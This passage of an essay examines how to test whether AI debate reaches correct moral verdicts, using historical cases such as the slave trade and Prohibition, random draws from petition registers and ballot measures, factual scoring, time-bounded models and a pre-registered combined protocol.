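Some anti-realists, including Karnofsky, think that people can make moral mistakes. On this view, the correct verdict is the one a person would reach after ideal reflection, and passing the test is evidence that debate reaches the same verdicts as reflection. Present values are relevant because people have had more than two centuries since 1788 to read the testimony of enslaved people and think about it. Where opinion changed because of war or commerce, a match between debate's verdict and present values is weaker evidence.

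If moral truth is what people would conclude after full reflection, the accuracy of present values is the share of present verdicts that would survive it. This is easier to investigate than mind-independent truth, since researchers can observe whether people keep their verdict on Prohibition after learning about the infant deaths. Nobody can observe complete reflection, but a verdict that people abandon after learning one new fact probably doesn't belong in the answer key.

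These anti-realists also have to decide whose reflection matters. A London shopkeeper from 1785 might turn against the slave trade after long thought and still condemn divorce. If the aim is to learn where his reflection would lead, a debate that leaves him opposed to divorce may have succeeded, but scoring it against modern answers would count that result as an error. Simulating a shopkeeper is an indirect way to learn where our own reflection would lead, if that is the aim instead.

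If debate passes the test, a relativist, who thinks moral claims are true only by the standards of a particular culture, learns only that debate agrees with the culture that supplied the answer key. The Blog of the APA reports a 2020 survey in which 94% of people in Sweden, but only 7% in Nigeria, said that society should accept homosexuality. A debate that ended in favor of acceptance would match a Swedish answer key but not a Nigerian one, and the relativist has no further standard for choosing between them. The score could still be useful to a company that wanted its AI system to respect local opinion.

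Even that company would have to decide where a culture begins and ends, because cultures blend into one another. The blog asks why the majority's view should bind gay people in Nigeria, who may see their own emancipation as plain progress. The same problem applies to the past. The House of Commons and the audience at Coachmakers Hall took opposite sides on abolition in the spring of 1791, so a relativist would have to choose between them before saying what was right by the standards of that year.

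## Designs that reduce the circularity

Any answer key will depend on someone's values, but an experimenter can limit how much present values affect the result. The easiest place to start is the choice of cases.

### Drawing cases from a register

An experimenter can draw causes at random from a register made without hindsight, such as the London debating notices, instead of listing them from memory. *Public Petitions to the House of Commons, 1780-1918* (Huzzey and Miller) provides a much larger register, with more than a million petitions sorted by subject. It also counts signatures from 1833, which total 165 million. *Petitions to the House of Commons II* (Miller 2023) puts the number of different issues at about 33,000. Another possible source is the thousands of amendments to the US Constitution that members of Congress have proposed, of which the states have ratified only 27.

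An experimenter using petitions has to decide whether to draw individual petitions or issues. According to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*, people sent the two houses more than 16,000 petitions for women's votes between 1866 and 1918. A petition drawn at random from the Commons register therefore has up to about a 1.6% chance of being about women's votes, while an issue drawn at random has a 1 in 33,000 chance. Drawing petitions makes the cause up to 500 times more likely to appear, which brings back the bias toward famous campaigns. Drawing issues will produce many that are too local or technical for a moral debate.

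A compromise is to draw issues from petitions but leave out those with few signatures. *Petitions to Parliament*, a July 1833 list of leading petition subjects in the magazine Monthly Repository, shows what this might produce. It includes equal rights for Jews and the secret ballot, which most people now support, but also objections to a tax on houses and windows and to a new school system in Ireland, on which few people now have a view. The magazine left out petitions against beer and spirit shops because so few people had signed them. A signature threshold would have removed this early temperance campaign, the kind of cause that later led to Prohibition.

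Before running any debates, the experimenter publishes the cases, the wording, the dates, the instructions to the judge and the number of runs. This prevents the experimenter from trying several versions of the slave trade case and reporting only the one with the best result. Petitions are a useful source for the wording because each contains a specific request that the experimenter can put to the judge unchanged.

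Petitions for repeal can also help identify regretted causes. In *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*, Huzzey and Miller describe an 1871 petition in which a quarter of a million women asked Parliament to repeal the Contagious Diseases Acts, which allowed invasive examinations of suspected prostitutes in garrison towns. Few people would defend these laws today, so the experimenter could use the repeal as a vindicated cause and the Acts as a regretted one.

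Sociologists have studied protest in a similar way. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which followed a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. The sample included failures, so Gamson could compare them with the successes. He found, for example, that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several.

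Gamson also published the data, which let other researchers challenge the results. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalyzed them and found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on its success, and that national crises mattered more. A later team ran the same analysis on Gamson's sample, Goldstone's revised version and its own version. Another critic pointed out that one group's success might depend on another's, so the 53 cases weren't independent. Causes in a petition register are linked in the same way, because the same people often campaigned for several of them.

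Drawing causes at random does not improve the answer key, and it adds work. If only one in ten causes has a settled verdict, the experimenter must draw about 300 to get 30 that can be scored.

### Checking facts that were in dispute

The answer key depends least on present values where the debaters disagree about a fact. To use such disagreements, the experimenter lists factual claims that people made at the time and that later evidence settled. The judge gives each claim a probability before and after the debate. A common penalty is

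(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the judge's probability and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose a debater defends the slave trade by claiming that fewer than 5% of captives die on the voyage. The claim is false, since Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* gives a death rate of 10–15% for the Atlantic trade. If the debate lowers the judge's probability that the claim is true from 0.7 to 0.2, the squared-error penalty falls from 0.49 to 0.04. This counts as an improvement even if the judge still votes for the trade.

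Some useful claims are harder to settle, such as the slaveholders' claim that enslaved people were better off than free workers in the North. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson, a philosopher, replies that people kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. This evidence is strong, and a judge in 1850 could have used it, but it is less exact than a count of deaths.

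Factual scoring can also catch a debate that reaches an approved verdict for a bad reason. In 1932 many people supported the repeal of Prohibition because they thought drinking had increased under it, when it had probably fallen. If a debater persuaded the judge with this claim, the debate would count as a success under agreement scoring, but factual scoring would mark the claim as wrong.

A judge can get every fact right, though, and still give the captives' suffering no weight. Factual scoring would also add little new evidence, because experiments on COVID-19 claims and little-known technologies have already tested debate on facts. It would mainly show whether those results hold in old disputes, where facts are mixed with moral argument.

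### People who changed their minds

Another option is to ask what people who lived through a change thought of it afterward. They knew the values of the time and also saw the results.

John D. Rockefeller Jr., García-Jimeno's example of a disappointed supporter of Prohibition, seems an ideal witness. He never drank, and his family was among the strongest backers of the Anti-Saloon League, the leading group campaigning for the ban. Dighe, in *Reversal of Fortune*, reports that the family gave the League $128,898 in 1918, while state legislatures were considering the amendment. But in a letter published in newspapers on June 7, 1932, Rockefeller called for repeal because he believed the ban had failed to win public support and did more harm than good. He still wanted people to drink less, so his verdict agrees with the usual modern one without relying on modern attitudes to alcohol.

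Dighe also gives reasons to doubt that Rockefeller changed his mind simply in response to evidence. In 1926 Rockefeller declined to testify before Congress because he thought there was too little accurate information about drinking and crime. He also commissioned a study, but it was too cautious to change many minds, including his own. As late as April 1932 he wrote that nobody knew whether the country was better off with Prohibition. In his letter two months later, he repeated the doubtful claim that drinking had increased. Pickard reported in *News Review of Current Events the World Over* that prohibitionists disputed Rockefeller's account at the time.

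Dighe suggests that Rockefeller may have acted in large part out of concern for his family's place in history. Once he and his advisers expected repeal, they had reason to distance themselves from a policy that people would remember as a failure. If so, Rockefeller was partly predicting the answer key, and a scorer who cited him to support that key would be arguing in a circle.

His verdict also depended on how he ranked his values. Lake Wakatip Mail's *Rockfellow Admits He Was Wrong* (1935) quotes him as accepting that repeal might lead to a wave of heavy drinking, but giving priority to ending lawlessness. Someone who cared most about infant deaths could have agreed with him about crime and still wanted to keep the ban.

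Famous converts are a biased sample. Newspaper editorials favored Rockefeller's letter by five to one, but letters from the public did so by just under two to one. Some members of Congress voted on both the Prohibition amendment in 1917 and its repeal in 1933, so an experimenter could count how many changed sides in each direction. That would avoid choosing people because they recanted, although politicians also had to worry about their voters.

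The same method works less well for the slave trade. John Newton, a deeply religious slave trader, at first saw nothing wrong with his work. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* says that he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had seriously begun to challenge the trade. His later verdict may therefore reflect the arguments that the test is meant to evaluate. The method also leaves out the captives who died on ships like his, since they could give no later verdict.

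### Answer keys from several dates

An answer key based only on Rockefeller's views would have listed Prohibition as vindicated in 1919, unsettled in April 1932 and regretted that June. A scorer can use such changes by writing separate keys for, say, 1900, 1930, 1960 and today, and comparing the same debate verdicts with each. Opinion polls can supply some answers from the 1930s on. For earlier dates the scorer has to rely on votes, newspapers and schoolbooks, which overrepresent educated opinion.

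If a modern model's verdicts match the 1900 key least and today's key best, debate may be finding better answers, or the model may be repeating the values in its training text. Experimenters can separate these explanations by running the same debates with time-bounded models. If the verdicts only reflect training, they will best match the key from around each model's cutoff date, whether that is 1913 or 2026. It would be more interesting if debate moved a judge whose training ended in 1913 toward answers that most people accepted only much later.

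Even that movement could be an accident. Suppose the 1930 key and today's key give opposite answers on 30 cases and the same answer on 60. Before debate, the 1913 judge sides with today's key on 6 of the 30, and matches the shared answer on 54 of the 60. Now suppose that debate just confuses the judge and replaces a fraction *f* of the verdicts with coin tosses. If the agreement rate was *r* before the debate, it becomes

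(1 − *f*)*r* + 0.5*f*.

When *f* is two thirds, agreement with today's key on the 30 disputed cases doubles, although the judge has learned nothing. Agreement drops sharply on the other 60 cases, which reveals the confusion.

| Situation | Sides with today's key where the keys disagree | Matches the shared answer where the keys agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 6 of 30 (20%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
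| After a debate that only confuses the judge | 12 of 30 (40%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| After a debate that moves the judge only on the disputed cases | 12 of 30 (40%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |

Causes that rose and then fell are especially useful because a judge can't match today's answer key by following the trend of the time. For example, support for eugenic sterilization grew in the United States between 1913 and 1930, but most people now reject it. A judge from 1913 who followed the trend would have approved of it.

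Scoring a protocol against answer keys from several periods can reveal whether it copies the views of its own period, but not which period was right. A debate may anticipate today's values because the debaters found better reasons, or because they used the same rhetoric that later persuaded the public.

### Scoring how opinion changed

A scorer could instead examine how the judge reached its answer, rather than whether that answer was the approved one. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we can know that the change of opinion about slavery was moral learning "without begging the question in favor of our current beliefs". She proposes looking for the correction of bias. In the Prindle Institute interview, she compares this to medical trials in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the real drug. Blinding doesn't guarantee a true result, but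 it makes the result more trustworthy, and researchers can see that before they know the result.

Anderson illustrates uncorrected bias with the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery in the eighteenth century. He thought women should have equal rights immediately because withholding equality violated their rights. He also thought slavery violated the rights of enslaved people, yet he proposed to free most of them only after decades. A critic can find this inconsistency using Condorcet's own principle, not a modern one.

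An experimenter could test an AI judge for the same bias by describing two proposals with the same facts and changing only which group would have to wait for its rights. The experimenter could also run a debate about the slave trade with and without testimony from captives, replacing the testimony with irrelevant text of the same length. If only the testimony changes the verdict, the judge is responding to something relevant. Scoring this test doesn't require an answer key for the slave trade, but somebody has to decide that the testimony is relevant.

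Anderson's account also challenges AI debate itself. She thinks argument did little to correct slaveholders, who wrote volumes in defense of slavery, many of them sincerely. She thinks contention mattered more, a term that includes escapes, boycotts, petitions and protests as well as argument. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) extends this to the period after emancipation, when Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labor. Freed people contested the terms and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. If she is right, a protocol made entirely of speeches leaves out much of what corrected the error. But she relies heavily on the history of slavery. Children and animals have gained some legal protection without organizing a movement, so resistance by the victims can't be the only route to reform.

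The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who sees moral progress as solving problems, gives a larger role to conversation. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) sets out his procedure, which starts when some people want relief from their situation. In an ideal conversation, everyone affected takes part, knows the relevant facts, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. They decide whether the complaint is urgent, then consider and try out responses until all of them would accept one. A change is progress if it would survive any number of further conversations of this kind. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* adds that he intends the method for real people, so a scorer could reasonably ask how close an AI debate comes to it.

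Kitcher's examples reintroduce present values. He works out what makes a good conversation by studying the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex relationships. He chose these cases because he was already confident that they were progress. A score based on the features these cases share would favor debates that resemble campaigns he admires.

Present-day moral judgments also enter through the rules of the conversation. A planter in 1788 would have refused to treat captives as equals in a conversation, and that refusal was a large part of what the abolitionists were arguing about. Kitcher describes a related problem, which he calls false consciousness. If women in a society have learned to accept their restrictions, nobody complains and the conversation never starts. He therefore wants societies to review such restrictions periodically even when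 nobody objects, but somebody still has to judge which ones are worth removing.

*Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* (Fuerstein, 2025) raises a similar objection to the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's account of progress as learning from experience. Opponents of immigration in the United States and Germany say they have learned from experience that it failed. Fuerstein thinks they are badly wrong, but admits that his explanation would rely on his own factual and moral views. He needs some idea of what is true to tell learning from its opposite. He prefers to judge progress by whether people are more satisfied with their society after informed and sympathetic reflection, a standard he bases on the philosopher John Dewey. He accepts that this standard depends on liberal principles.

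The circularity is still milder than with an ordinary answer key. As the Blog of the APA points out, anyone who claims moral progress has to say what would count as progress and then show that it happened. People who disagree about Prohibition could agree beforehand that a judge should hear both drinkers and drinkers' families. The agreed criteria might give an unwelcome result. Prohibition could score quite well because it followed decades of local experiments and a mass movement in which many women took part.

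### Verdicts on questions still open

An experimenter can prevent knowledge of the outcome from influencing the debaters or the choice of cases by recording debate verdicts on questions that people still dispute, such as assisted dying or the treatment of farm animals. The experimenter fixes the questions now, stores the transcripts and the models, and asks someone to score the verdicts in 2056.

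Waiting until 2056 to score the debates removes our hindsight but adds the scorer's. The scorer will use the values of 2056 and find them as natural as we find ours. If values drift at random for those thirty years, the score will measure how well debate predicted the drift.

The choice of scoring date can reverse the result. Suppose someone in 1758 had recorded a verdict against the slave trade. A scorer in 1788 would have found that Parliament still permitted the trade and that many Londoners doubted the country could afford to abolish it. A scorer in 1808 would have found it illegal. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains the timing of the British movement largely by the American Revolution and its aftermath. The politics changed far more between the two scoring dates than the merits of the case did.

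The debates might also influence the answer key by persuading people who read them. Sealing the verdicts until 2056 would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop similar AI systems from influencing people who consult them in the meantime. The results would also come thirty years later, when nobody uses the tested models anymore. Predictions about the effects of a new law are more practical, because researchers can check many of them within a few years.

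### Values that societies rarely give up

Any single date might mislead, so a scorer could look at very long periods. In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel proposes surveying many cultures over centuries or millennia. If societies tend to discover moral truths, they should move toward certain values from different starting points and rarely leave them for long. If values drift at random, no value should be especially hard to leave, and when one culture moves toward a value, others should be as likely to move away from it as toward it.

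A simple model shows what the survey would have to measure. Let *a* be the chance that a society without a value adopts it in a given century, and *b* the chance that a society with the value gives it up. The share of societies that hold the value, *x*, stops changing when as many adopt it as abandon it:

*a*(1 − *x*) = *bx*, so *x* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, half of societies will eventually hold the value. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.05, about 86% will. A scorer could limit the answer key to values with a high *a* and a low *b*, whatever people think of them today.

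Values can have this pattern without being correct. Schwitzgebel notes a rival theory that he calls Capitalist Dominance, in which history has a direction but not a moral one. Commenters on the essay suggest that groups whose members cooperate on a larger scale defeat smaller ones, and that a random walk with momentum keeps going in whatever direction it started. Schwitzgebel accepts the point about momentum, which is why he would compare cultures with one another instead of relying on a trend within one. But cultures that copied or conquered one another aren't independent evidence.

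A scorer could look for values that societies kept even when doing so cost them money. Britain's decision to end its slave trade while sugar was still profitable is a good example, because a simple economic explanation would predict the opposite. But one such case can't rule out every explanation based on power or wealth.

Another problem is that in 1750 this test would have made accepting slavery look like one of the values that societies discover and keep. The survey would have found slavery on most continents and few societies that had given it up for good.

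### A combined protocol

One experiment can combine the best parts of these designs by using American state ballot measures from 1914 to 1929. They are a better source than the petition register, because almost all the register's petitions are from before 1913, the earliest cutoff among the more capable time-bounded models. Voters decided hundreds of these measures, the official wording survives, and the results show what the public thought. In 1920, for example, Californians voted on compulsory vaccination, experiments on live animals and whether Japanese immigrants could own or lease farmland.

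The experiment would run as follows:

1. The experimenter lists every measure, removes those about bonds and salaries, and draws 150 at random. The wording, the dates, the instructions and the rules for failure are published before the first debate.
2. Two copies of a model with a 1913 cutoff argue each case, and a third copy judges it. All three receive the same packet of documents printed before the vote. The judge gives a verdict after reading the packet and another after the debate.
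3. Historians who have seen none of the transcripts write answer keys for 1930, 1960 and today, marking a case as unsettled where opinion was divided. They also list factual claims that later evidence settled.
4. Modern models repeat all the debates for comparison.

The judge model's verdicts before the debates should roughly match the real votes. If they match in fewer than 65% of cases, the judge is a poor stand-in for voters of the period, and the experimenter declares the test void without looking at the verdicts given after the debates. Setting this rule in advance prevents the experimenter from blaming the judge only when the results are disappointing.

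Suppose the judge passes that check, and that the real vote and today's key disagree on 30 cases and agree on 60. As in the earlier example, the judge sides with today's key on 6 of the 30 before debate and matches the shared answer on 54 of the 60. The protocol fails if any of these happens:

- The average penalty on the factual claims doesn't fall after debate.
- The judge sides with today's key on fewer than 12 of the 30 disputed cases after debate.
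- The judge matches fewer than 51 of the 60 shared answers after debate, which would suggest confusion.
- The judge approves more vindicated causes after debate but also approves more regretted ones, which would suggest a general taste for change.

The limits of 12 and 51 are judgment calls, and another experimenter might choose stricter ones, but it matters more that nobody can change them afterward. If the modern models match today's key on 28 of the 30 disputed cases while the 1913 judge still matches it on only 6, the protocol has failed, because the modern models could have learned those 28 answers from their training text.
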